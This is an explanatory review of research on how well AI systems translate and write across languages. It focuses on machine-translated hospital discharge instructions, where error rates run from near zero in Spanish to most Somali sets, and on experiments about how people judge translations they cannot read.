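Participants in the crop experiment also had better information than bilingual writers have. They could see that the AI was accurate on the easy crop, so they had no reason to judge its accuracy there by its record on the other crop. Someone who has used an assistant only in Spanish does not know how well it writes English, so a bad Spanish draft is a reasonable clue to the quality of its English.

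Suppose half of all assistants write well in both English and Spanish, a quarter write well only in English, and a quarter write well in neither. A new assistant then has a 75% chance of writing well in English. A poor Spanish draft rules out the first group, which leaves two groups of equal size and lowers the chance to 50%. A writer who sees that draft has reason to be more doubtful about the assistant's English, but not to give up on it without trying it. The writing experiment cannot show whether writers' doubt was reasonable or excessive, because the researchers did not measure what writers expected or how good each draft was.

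### Two opposite mistakes

Bilingual people who judge an assistant in one language by how well it worked in another can make two kinds of error. They may trust it in a language it handles badly because it worked well in the other, or stop using it in a language it handles well because it failed in the other.

Bilingual people who trust an assistant's answers in English may wrongly extend that trust to its answers in their other language. The mistake is hard to notice, because a fluent Somali answer with the wrong dose gives no obvious reason for doubt. This is mainly a danger with small models. The strongest models' exam scores barely differ between English and Yoruba, so carrying trust over is often reasonable with them, at least for simple factual questions.

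As models improve, relying on them too little may become a more common mistake than relying on them too much. A bilingual person who got poor Spanish text from a small model in 2024 may still avoid assistants that now write well in both languages. This harm is harder to see than a wrong answer, because the person just spends longer on a letter or goes without help.

People use a tool less after seeing it fail, even when no second language is involved. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI drawing ten diagrams and then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance to earn 50 cents. Those who had seen one error offered 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five offered 21 cents. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. If people judge languages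 in the same way, a failure in a low-resource language could reduce their use of an assistant as much as a failure in English, even though it is weaker evidence about the assistant's English.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when quality may differ between languages. A notice that the assistant makes more mistakes in Somali than in English would address both errors, because it would give users a reason to be cautious about answers in Somali without discrediting those in English. The notice would have to be in Somali to reach the people who need it most, and it would have to be accurate for the particular model, since the gap varies so much between models.

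Bilingual people can also ask an important question in both languages. Comparing the answers would expose many errors like those on the Persian engineering exam, which models often made in only one language. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, however confident both sound. Matching answers are more likely to be right, but the model may have made the same mistake in both languages.

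## Hospital discharge instructions translated by AI

When patients leave a hospital, staff usually give them *discharge instructions*, a written sheet on how to take medicines, care for a wound and recognise symptoms that mean they should come back. Many patients in the United States cannot read theirs. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language.

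Hospitals can order a professional translation, but it often takes several days, and by then the patient is at home. Machine translation takes seconds. Most people who need it cannot check it against the English, so the rate of mistakes that could harm someone matters a great deal.

### Real instructions from a children's hospital

The most careful test, from Seattle Children's Hospital, is *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). It used 34 sets of instructions that the hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Half were longer than 243 words. Professional translators and an AI system each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the languages other than English that the hospital needs most.

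The AI system was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a *neural machine translation* system built only to translate, unlike a general language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. The hospital had tried both kinds on two sets of instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the dedicated translator, and its technical leaders worried that a language model would generate false information.

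The hospital also tried to improve the translator by supplying 1,917 documents it had previously translated into Spanish, 433 into Vietnamese and 216 into Chinese. In a small trial, only the Vietnamese output improved. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali, the language with the least text to learn from.

For scoring, Martos and colleagues split the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Two more professional translators per language divided the sections between them. They saw the English and a translation, but did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the translation. The same translator scored both versions of each section, so a strict scorer would mark both down.

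### What counts as harm

The translators scored each section from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy (whether the information was complete and accurate), meaning (whether the translation kept the substance and connotations) and the severity of any errors. They judged severity by the errors' likely effect on the patient's care.

| Score | Expected effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | A nasogastric tube, to be checked before each feeding, became a "test tube" |
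| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the heart specialist, became unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | The word "on-call" went missing before a doctor's phone number, but the number and the hours remained |

Martos and colleagues called an error *clinically impactful* if it scored 1, 2 or 3. When a translator was unsure, two paediatricians rescored the error. These scores are predictions based on reading the translations, and nobody checked whether a family did anything differently because of one.

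The next table shows the percentage of sections, and of whole instruction sets, that contained at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

In Somali, the AI produced only one of 34 sets of instructions without such an error, which makes it useless for this purpose. The Somali text also scored 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many parents would have noticed that something was wrong. The Chinese translations may be more dangerous because their errors are harder to notice. They scored 3.0 for fluency and 4.2 for adequacy, yet half of their sections contained an error that could affect care.

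The professional translations had many errors too. The scorers found a clinically impactful error in 59% of the professional Chinese sets, so either professional translation is worse than hospitals assume or the scale is strict. Either way, the AI's error rate means little until one subtracts the errors a human translator would have made.

The Spanish result is good but less certain than the matching 7% figures make it look. Eight of the AI's 34 sets of Spanish instructions had an impactful error, compared with four of the professionals' sets. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a study of 34 sets could also miss a real doubling in the share of sets with such errors.

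Blinding was probably imperfect, since clumsy Somali would make scorers suspect a machine translation, and they might have marked it down for that reason. This bias is unlikely to explain much of the gap between 13% and 92%.

### Much lower rates in other hospitals

Other researchers have found far less harm. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, San Francisco tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. The researchers found potential for clinical harm in at most 6% of instruction sets.

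*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) also found good results in Chinese. It compared how ChatGPT-4o, Google Translate and professional medical interpreters translated 53 instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Emergency staff had written the instructions, and their spelling mistakes were left in. Clinically significant errors were about equally common with all three methods, and the scorers often mistook the machine translations for professional ones.

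*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, on 100 real instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 out of 5 for severity, meaning they saw almost no risk. One reviewer gave a translation a 3 because it rendered "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team later accepted as one of several correct terms. The study did not compare the results with human translations. The team had also refined its prompt on instructions from the same hospital, so the results might be somewhat worse at another.

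Wu and colleagues wrote four short discharge instruction sheets modelled on real ones and translated them with the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One hospital translator per language scored the results in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced nothing that the translators considered potentially harmful. Copilot and Google Translate both produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sheets and one of the four Portuguese sheets. In a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate translated "dates" as the Albanian word for "appointments".

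The translators also objected when a tool translated the names of medicines, because patients need the English name to find the right box at an American pharmacy.

*Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a test by researchers in Boston, who used 20 standard instructions for children's conditions. ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but worse in Haitian Creole, where potentially significant errors appeared in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of the professionals'.

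### Why one hospital finds 6% and another 88%

Chinese is the most useful language for comparing these studies because several of them tested it. In Seattle, 88% of the sets of discharge instructions the AI translated into Chinese had a clinically impactful error, while at UCSF, at most 6% had potential for harm.

Some differences between published rates come from the unit that researchers count. A whole sheet fails if any part of it fails, so longer sheets fail more often. The Seattle sets had an average of 4.35 sections. If each Spanish section had a 6.8% chance of containing an impactful error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a set would be:

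1 − (1 − 0.068)^4.35 ≈ 26%

The actual figure was 24%, which makes Spanish translations that looked fairly safe at 7% look rather risky. The difference in counting cannot explain the gap in Chinese, though, because both Chinese figures count whole sets.

The definition of harm probably explains much of the difference. Seattle's scale included anything that might delay care, and by that standard 59% of professional Chinese translations also failed, so no method could have achieved 6% with those scorers. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the translators could rate an unexplained abbreviation as harmful, but they did not rate ChatGPT's omission of "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian as harmful.

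Studies also use different standards for judging whether AI translation is as good as a professional's. A *non-inferiority* test checks whether the AI is worse by more than a set margin. Martos and colleagues allowed a difference of less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale, while the 2026 comparison of ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate allowed 0.5. An AI that scored 0.3 points lower could fail the first test and pass the second. But the Azure system's Chinese translations scored 0.9 points lower for severity, which would fail both.

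The human translations may also have differed in quality. Martos and colleagues used a translation company, while the 2026 comparison used medical interpreters, who mostly work with speech. AI may match an interpreter's written translation more easily than a translator's.

The choice of system must also matter, but the evidence does not show that language models are safe and dedicated translators are dangerous. Google Translate, a dedicated translator, did well in Chinese in both of the other studies. To separate the effect of the system from that of the scoring, the same people would have to score translations of the same sheets by Azure, Google Translate and ChatGPT. The Seattle comparison, with two sets per language, was too small for this.

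Language has the clearest effect. In Seattle, the source text, rating scale and company behind the AI were the same for every language, but the share of sections with an impactful error ranged from 7% in Spanish to 92% in Somali. Different people scored each language, and some may have been stricter than others. However, error rates for professional translations varied only from 7% to 20%, so strictness cannot account for most of the range in the AI translations.

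In 2021, Taira, Kreger and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers to score translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. Wu and colleagues report that the translations were 94% accurate in Spanish, near 80% in Chinese and Vietnamese, and 55% in Armenian.

### Newer models and the trouble with automatic scores

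All of these systems are old, and the best evidence on later models comes from *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all from 2025. The models translated 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. Software converted the original and back-translated texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

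Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954. These scores are encouraging after the poor results of 2024 and would fit the narrowing gaps in exam scores, but they are still weak evidence about safety. The professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, while Claude's own translations scored 0.987. Claude may not have translated better than the professionals, though. A literal translation comes back closer to the original English than a natural one does, so literal translations probably score higher.

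A different automatic score, which compared the models' translations with the professional ones, did show a gap, averaging 0.879 in the high-resource languages and 0.837 in Haitian Creole and Tagalog. The leaflets are also public, so they and their translations may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers shuffled the sentences to test for this, most results hardly changed, but Claude's score in Tagalog fell by 6%. Notes written in a hurry on a busy ward would be harder to translate than a polished leaflet.

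No doctor or translator read the output, and automatic scores can miss the errors that hurt people. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, describes a University of Colorado study that compared such scores with clinicians' judgements. The scores often failed to detect wrong medicine instructions, missing warnings about when to return, and lost or added negatives.

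Suppose a sheet should read "Take this medicine with food every six hours" and the translation means "Do not take this medicine with food every six hours." The translation would score fairly well on a measure based on shared words, because it has all eight words of the correct sentence and adds only two. Scores based on embeddings can also fail to distinguish "daily" from "twice daily".

People who read the output in less common languages still find serious faults. At Harborview Medical Center, also in Seattle, Jue (2026) had hospital translators read phrases from ChatGPT and Google Translate in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali without the English original. Both tools had produced nonsense and invented words. Jue gives no counts and does not name the version of ChatGPT, so this shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. None of these studies had people count harmful errors in Somali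 from a model released in 2026, which is the number a hospital would most want.

### Having a translator correct the AI's draft

A hospital can have a professional translator correct an AI draft, a practice called *post-editing*. US rules require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical medical text. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared post-editing with GPT-4o alone and with professional translation from scratch.

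Researchers took 20 passages, each about 75 words long, that doctors at a children's hospital had written for particular patients, and had them translated into six languages. Forty-two translators, clinicians and family carers rated the translations without knowing which method had produced them. GPT-4o alone did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations and 3.9 for corrected GPT-4o drafts. In Bengali, which also has relatively little digital text, GPT-4o did as well as the professionals, so a hospital cannot predict translation quality just from how much text a language has online.

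Across all languages, raters preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4% of the time. Correcting a draft was also much faster in every language except Armenian. The table gives the average minutes per passage.

| Language | Translating from scratch | Correcting GPT-4o's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 |
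| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| Average | 16.8 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o's Armenian draft was poor, so it makes sense that correcting it took a long time. Its Somali was also poor, yet correcting it took under four minutes, less than half the time for Spanish. The corrected Somali scored lower than the professional translation for adequacy and fluency, but about the same for meaning and severity. The Somali editor may have worked quickly or left too many errors in place. Different people did the editing and the translating, so the times also reflect how fast each person works.

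In *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) worry that editors may come to rely on the AI. They suggest that the software sometimes prompt editors to justify leaving a sentence unchanged. They also warn that correcting a poor draft can take more work than translating from scratch. They advise hospitals to begin with the languages and documents that the AI handles well.

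Experience outside medicine is similar. *Direction matters* (2025) cites an analysis of 90 million translated words in which post-editing was 66% faster on average, ranging from 130% faster to 7% slower depending on the language pair.

Brewster and colleagues did not measure cost. *A prospective observational study of machine translation software* (2015) reports that a company charged $169 to translate a 900-word document into Arabic and $84 to edit a machine translation of it. Those prices are out of date, but a saving of about half is consistent with the newer timings.

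At $10 per million tokens, the price used in the earlier example, an AI draft of a 243-word sheet in Somali would cost about a cent. A hospital that runs its own model to keep patient records private pays more. Lopez and colleagues put the rent of one suitable processor at $4.74 an hour in May 2025, or about $41,500 for a year of continuous use. For most hospitals, the main expense would still be the translator's time.

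If the average times hold, translators who now produce 100 short passages from scratch could correct about 237 AI translations in the same time. But these times don't include the wait for an available translator. A seven-minute job that comes in on a Saturday night would have to wait until Monday if nobody who reads Somali is on duty before then.

### What patients understood

An accurate translation can still fail to help a patient, who may not read it or may already know what it says. Researchers have seldom checked whether AI translations help patients. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) found 19 studies of such translations. None involved patients, and only one involved members of the public.

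*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026) describes an emergency department pilot of AI-translated discharge instructions. In the first phase, 22 patients who preferred Spanish received the usual instructions from their doctor. In the second phase, 43 patients received the usual instructions and a Spanish translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5 before they left. A Spanish-speaking doctor checked each translation within 24 hours.

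The doctor found a clinically significant error in one of the 43 translations (2.3%). Claude had translated "driving" as *conducción*, which can also mean "conduction". With so few translations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Up to eight days later, researchers asked patients about seven subjects, including their diagnosis, prescriptions and follow-up appointments, and scored their understanding from 1 to 4. Patients with and without a translation differed clearly only on *return precautions*, the symptoms for which a patient should return to hospital. The median score was 1 without a translation and 2 with one.

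The improvement on return precautions is welcome because they matter most when no doctor or interpreter is around to ask, but a median of 2 out of 4 is still poor. Both groups scored between 3.5 and 4 on most other subjects, which left little room for a translation to help. These patients had probably already learned the main points in conversation, through an interpreter, a relative or Spanish-speaking staff.

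Even the one improvement is uncertain. A difference that large would arise by chance 0.9% of the time, but the researchers compared seven topics. A simple correction for this multiplies the figure by seven, giving 6.3%, just above the usual 5% limit. The researchers reached by phone only 13 of the 22 patients without translations and 30 of the 43 with them, and those who answered may have understood more than those who did not. The researchers also did not assign patients to the groups at random. If staff explained return precautions more carefully during the second phase, perhaps because they knew about the study, the scores would have risen without any translation.

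*The Hidden Impact of Language Barriers in Health Care* (Mass General Brigham, 2026) describes a study in which Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated conversations with an AI interpreter and with a human interpreter on video. They liked the AI's speed and privacy for routine matters but preferred a person for complicated or upsetting conversations. The study covered spoken interpretation and measured patients' preferences, not their understanding.

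### When the alternative is a sheet in English

Nearly all of these studies compare AI with a professional translator. That comparison is unrealistic for most patients, because without AI they would have received their instructions only in English.

Elaine Khoong, who led an earlier UCSF study of Google Translate, has made this argument since 2019. She told Medical Xpress (2019) about an emergency patient with a neck injury who went home with a protective collar but did not understand that it had to be worn. The patient came back holding the collar and the English instructions, and asked what the instructions said. In the UCSF study, Google Translate was accurate for 92% of the Spanish and 81% of the Chinese. Khoong told Becker's Hospital Review that using it was more useful than providing nothing.

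The argument for using AI translations is strong for Spanish. In Seattle, the AI made about as many serious errors per section as professional translators did, and reviewers in Boston found almost none. Withholding an AI translation until a professional is available would leave many patients with instructions they cannot read, to avoid errors that a professional might also make.

Whether a Somali translation is better than English instructions depends on the system. Azure's translations had a serious error in 33 of 34 sets, and a translation like that could easily be worse than English. Patients who can't read an English sheet know they haven't understood it and may ask, as the patient with the collar eventually did, but those given a Somali sheet that tells them to check a "test tube" may think they have the right instructions. A newer model may have fixed much of this, but a hospital should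 test it with Somali readers before relying on it. No study here compared outcomes for families who received an AI translation in a low-resource language with outcomes for families who received only English.

Some precautions take little effort. Khoong's team suggested that patients read the translation while staff go through the instructions aloud, so that patients can point out anything confusing. The team also suggested sending the English version home for relatives who can read it. Jue recommends going over the sheet with a phone or video interpreter before the patient leaves, which takes an interpreter's time but avoids the wait for a written translation.

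In the emergency department pilot, patients received the translation immediately and a doctor checked it within a day. If the hospital phones patients when the doctor finds an error, the call could correct a wrong appointment date in time, but it may come too late for a wrong dose.

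## How people judge a translation they cannot check

A nurse who hands over a discharge sheet translated into Somali can usually read only the English original, and the patient can read only the translation. Both have to decide whether to rely on the translation without being able to compare the two. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland tested people in each position. In one experiment, museum visitors used English translations of messages in Spanish, which few of them knew well. In the other, English speakers decided whether to pass on Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance.

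### Finding a lost item in a museum

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran their experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages, one at a time, in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described, and rated their confidence in that choice. The program then told them whether they had chosen the right picture.

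The first and last translations were correct. The two in between contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three types.

| Type of error | Meaning of the Spanish | English translation shown | Effect on the choice of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol | None, because "white speakers" is enough to identify it |
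| Wrong meaning, harmless | I went up to the third floor | Take it to the third floor | None, because the floor is still right |
| Wrong meaning, misleading | I stepped on letters and signs of many languages | Write letters and signs of many languages | Suggests sticky notes on a wall instead of letters on a floor |

In the last example, the translation turned *pisé* ("I stepped on") into "write". Xiao and colleagues also used this sentence as an example of a harmless error, with a different wrong picture of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen. Nothing in that picture matched "write", so the mistranslation was less likely to mislead. The harm an error does therefore depends on the decision someone has to make as well as on the translation.

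### Who noticed the errors

Of the visitors, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it very well. Those who knew it very well noticed all three types of error. Visitors with some Spanish gave lower ratings to clumsy translations but not to those with the wrong meaning. Visitors with no Spanish rated all three types about as highly as correct translations.

People who knew no Spanish did not rate the clumsy wording lower, which is surprising because English speakers who had checked the material beforehand could spot it from the English alone. Perhaps those who saw "aol" next to a Spanish sentence assumed it was a name or a foreign term. The study could also have missed a moderate difference, because its 63 people were split among three types of error and only about 21 saw each type.

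Misleading errors made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, while fluent speakers did about as well as they did with correct translations. Anyone who always followed a misleading translation would do worse than by guessing between the two pictures, which would be right half the time. None of the error types significantly changed visitors' confidence in their choices.

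Afterwards, visitors reported whether they judged the translations by intuition, comparing the two texts or using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who saw misleading errors were more likely to say they compared the texts, but comparing did not help people who knew little Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that many people relied on a translation because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure it was right.

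That conclusion fits the finding that people with less Spanish were less confident, but the task also left them few alternatives, because visitors had to choose a picture and had no option to look up *pisé* or ask a Spanish speaker. Even without Spanish, they could notice that a message beginning with "Write" made little sense when the woman was describing where she had been.

Users in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) learned with practice to predict when a speech translation system was likely to be wrong, especially if they knew some of the original language. They relied mainly on visible signs of error, so errors in fluent sentences probably remain the hardest to predict.

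### Clumsy wording and trust

Visitors also rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 after harmless errors in meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after clumsy wording. Both differences from 3.00 were statistically significant but small.

Clumsy wording did not stop visitors from finding the right picture, but it lowered their willingness to use the tool about as much as errors that led them to the wrong one. When an error in meaning was harmless, visitors also chose the right picture, and the program confirmed their choice. These errors probably lowered willingness less because visitors never found out about them.

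This fits the earlier research on trust that Carpuat and colleagues review. Fluency is the one quality readers can judge without knowing the original. It can be a useful guide when a system both writes and translates badly, as the Seattle system did in Somali, but not when fluent text has the wrong meaning.

### Deciding whether to share health guidance

For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked people to imagine a Spanish-speaking neighbour who could not read COVID-19 guidance in English. They recruited 73 people in the United States who spoke English as a first language and knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each person saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review first.

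Ten of the translations were safe and ten were not, according to the majority of five bilingual judges. The unsafe ones contained errors that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose, mostly by changing the meaning of a phrase or leaving one out. Participants first decided without help. They then saw one of four aids and decided again:

- *Error highlights* marked words in the Spanish text that were probably wrong. They came from *quality estimation*, software that predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with.
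- A *written explanation* by Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
- A *back-translation* by Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- A *question-and-answer table* showed answers to questions about the sentence, taken once from the original English and once from the back-translation.

### One sentence in the question table

The table uses a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat introduced in *AskQE* (2025). GPT-4o lists the simple facts in an English sentence, and another program removes any that contradict the sentence. Llama 3 then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question from both English texts. The table shows matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

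In one English sentence from *AskQE*, 2,692 of 7,162 COVID-19 patients (37.6%) had an underlying health condition or risk factor and 4,470 (62.4%) had none. The faulty Spanish translation swaps the two groups, so most patients appear to have had a condition or risk factor.

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases are there? | 7,162 | 7162 |
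| How many patients had a condition or risk factor? | 2,692 | 4470 |
| What percentage had one? | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| How many had none? | 4,470 | 2692 |
| What percentage had none? | 62.4% | 37.6% |

An English speaker who checked only the numbers in the Spanish text would find all five in the right order. The back-translation would contain the error, but the reader would have to notice a misplaced "not" in a long sentence. In the table, four of the five answers differ, which is easy to notice.

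The table can also raise false alarms. When a Spanish translation used "clean your hands" for "wash your hands", the answers differed even though the advice was the same. The table can miss errors too if nobody asks the right question. One faulty translation wrongly added that people had to register their address as well as their real name to get a public transport card. The answer to "Is real-name registration mandatory for public transit cards?" was "yes" for both texts, and only a second question revealed the error.

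Ki and colleagues also tested *AskQE* on errors that translation systems made in biomedical texts. Its scores correlated at 0.265 with professional translators' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This was the highest correlation among the automatic methods they compared, but it is still weak.

### Which aids improved decisions

About 18 people used each aid. The table gives the percentage of their decisions that were correct before and after they saw the aid, and the percentage of unsafe translations they would still have shared.

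| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Unsafe translations still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 45.4 |
| Written explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 31.9 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 31.3 |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved decisions. Accuracy rose by 10.6 points with the question table and 11.3 with back-translation, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the table to the back-translation it is built from. Ki and colleagues consider the table the most effective aid because people who used it made the most correct decisions, but that group had also done best without help.

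Highlights probably helped least because they marked words in a language the participants could not read. One person called them "so pointless" because they did not show what the marked words meant.

Written explanations led people to correct a wrong decision about as often as back-translation and the question table did, in roughly 19% of all cases. But explanations also led people to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for the other two aids. In most of these new mistakes, people now wanted a good translation reviewed. Participants still rated all three aids equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

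Without any aid, people would have shared 49% of the unsafe translations, about what chance would produce. With the question table, they would still have shared 31%, so the table cannot replace a bilingual reviewer where a mistake could injure someone.

Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, which is probably more than a good system would produce in Spanish. Suppose only 10 in 100 translations are unsafe and people judge translations as well as they did in the experiment. With the question table, they would hold back about 7 unsafe translations and 14 safe ones, and share the other 3 unsafe ones. With no aid, they would hold back about 5 unsafe translations and 24 safe ones. In this example, much of the table's benefit comes from sending fewer safe translations for unnecessary review.

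### Earlier experiments with back-translation

Back-translation did less well in earlier research. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write messages for online forms in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request to a hotel. They typed in English and could reword their message until they were satisfied with the translation. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve the translations.

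One reason is that people who reworded a message could lose part of its meaning. When users revised messages with only a back-translation to guide them, the translations matched the English they typed 0.33 points better, but that English matched the message they had to convey 0.24 points less well, which largely cancelled the gain. Zouhar and colleagues note that some raters may have counted any change of wording as a change of meaning, in which case the actual loss was smaller.

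Rewording is also hard for someone who cannot read the result. One user changed "English" to "English language" in the sentence "I teach my son English", which corrected a Czech translation that had used the word for an Englishman. Another changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a sentence about an identity card, and the Czech translation became worse.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for hospitals. Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, along with Chinese translations by Google Translate. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. One group was given a back-translation, and the other a quality estimate, which rated the translation as keeping all, most or only some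 of the original meaning.

Quality estimates improved the doctors' overall score, which combines accuracy and confidence, while back-translations did not. But back-translations were better at revealing dangerous errors. The table shows the percentage of doctors who made the right decision about four faulty translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
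|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Medicines for epileptic seizures | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |

The software that produced the quality estimates rated two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the original, so a doctor who trusted it would have handed them over. With a back-translation, doctors could see that a sentence no longer made medical sense, but doctors with quality estimates were better at recognising good translations. Mehandru and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two.

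These experiments gave people different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Back-translation helped people decide whether to use a finished translation, particularly when it contained a serious error. It helped much less when people had to improve a translation they could not read.

### More confidence without more accuracy

A back-translation gives people something they can read, and a sensible English sentence is reassuring even when it proves little and hides an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual manuals for farm machinery, reports that early research found that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could come back into English perfectly. A word-for-word translation of the idiom may mean nothing in the other language, but translating it back word for word restores the original.

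Users' confidence can also come from features unrelated to accuracy. Zouhar and colleagues tested three Czech systems, and the fastest produced slightly worse translations than the most accurate one. Users were about equally confident in these two, possibly because the faster one responded so quickly. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and translation quality was only 0.14.

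The score that Mehandru and colleagues used can make this problem harder to see. It counts a correct decision as a gain and a wrong one as a loss, in proportion to the person's confidence on a scale from 1 to 5:

score for each decision = confidence ÷ 5 if correct, or −(confidence ÷ 5) if wrong

Suppose someone makes 60 correct decisions out of 100 and always reports a confidence of 3. Their average score is 12%. If their confidence rises to 5 with the same 60 correct decisions, the score rises to 20%. The doctors' average rose by a similar amount with quality estimates, from 11.2% to 19.6%, so part of that improvement may have come from greater confidence instead of better decisions. The Maryland sharing experiment used the same score but also reported plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

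### People who can read only the translation

Most participants in these experiments were English speakers, and the experiments on aids tested only people who could read the original. A Somali-speaking parent with a translated medicine label can read the translation but not the English original. A back-translation would be in English, so she couldn't read that either. Highlights might help her more than they helped the Americans, since the marked words would be in her own language, but an explanation or a question table would have to be in Somali. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that their aids would need these changes, and they did not test the aids with such readers.

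Many speakers of smaller languages probably use translation tools to read text written in larger ones. Merx, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource Machine Translation*, analysed 100,000 requests to a translation service for Tetun, the main shared language of Timor-Leste. Users, many of them students on phones, typically translated from a larger language into Tetun, on subjects that included science and health care. An aid for judging translations would be of little use to people who used the service because they didn't know the larger language well, if the aid required good knowledge of that language.

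Readers can catch some mistakes by putting a text through several translation tools and comparing the results, since a disagreement reveals a mistake. Carpuat and colleagues report that some people do this, and that experiments have found benefits from showing two translations. Translations that agree can still be wrong, as can matching answers to a question asked in two languages.

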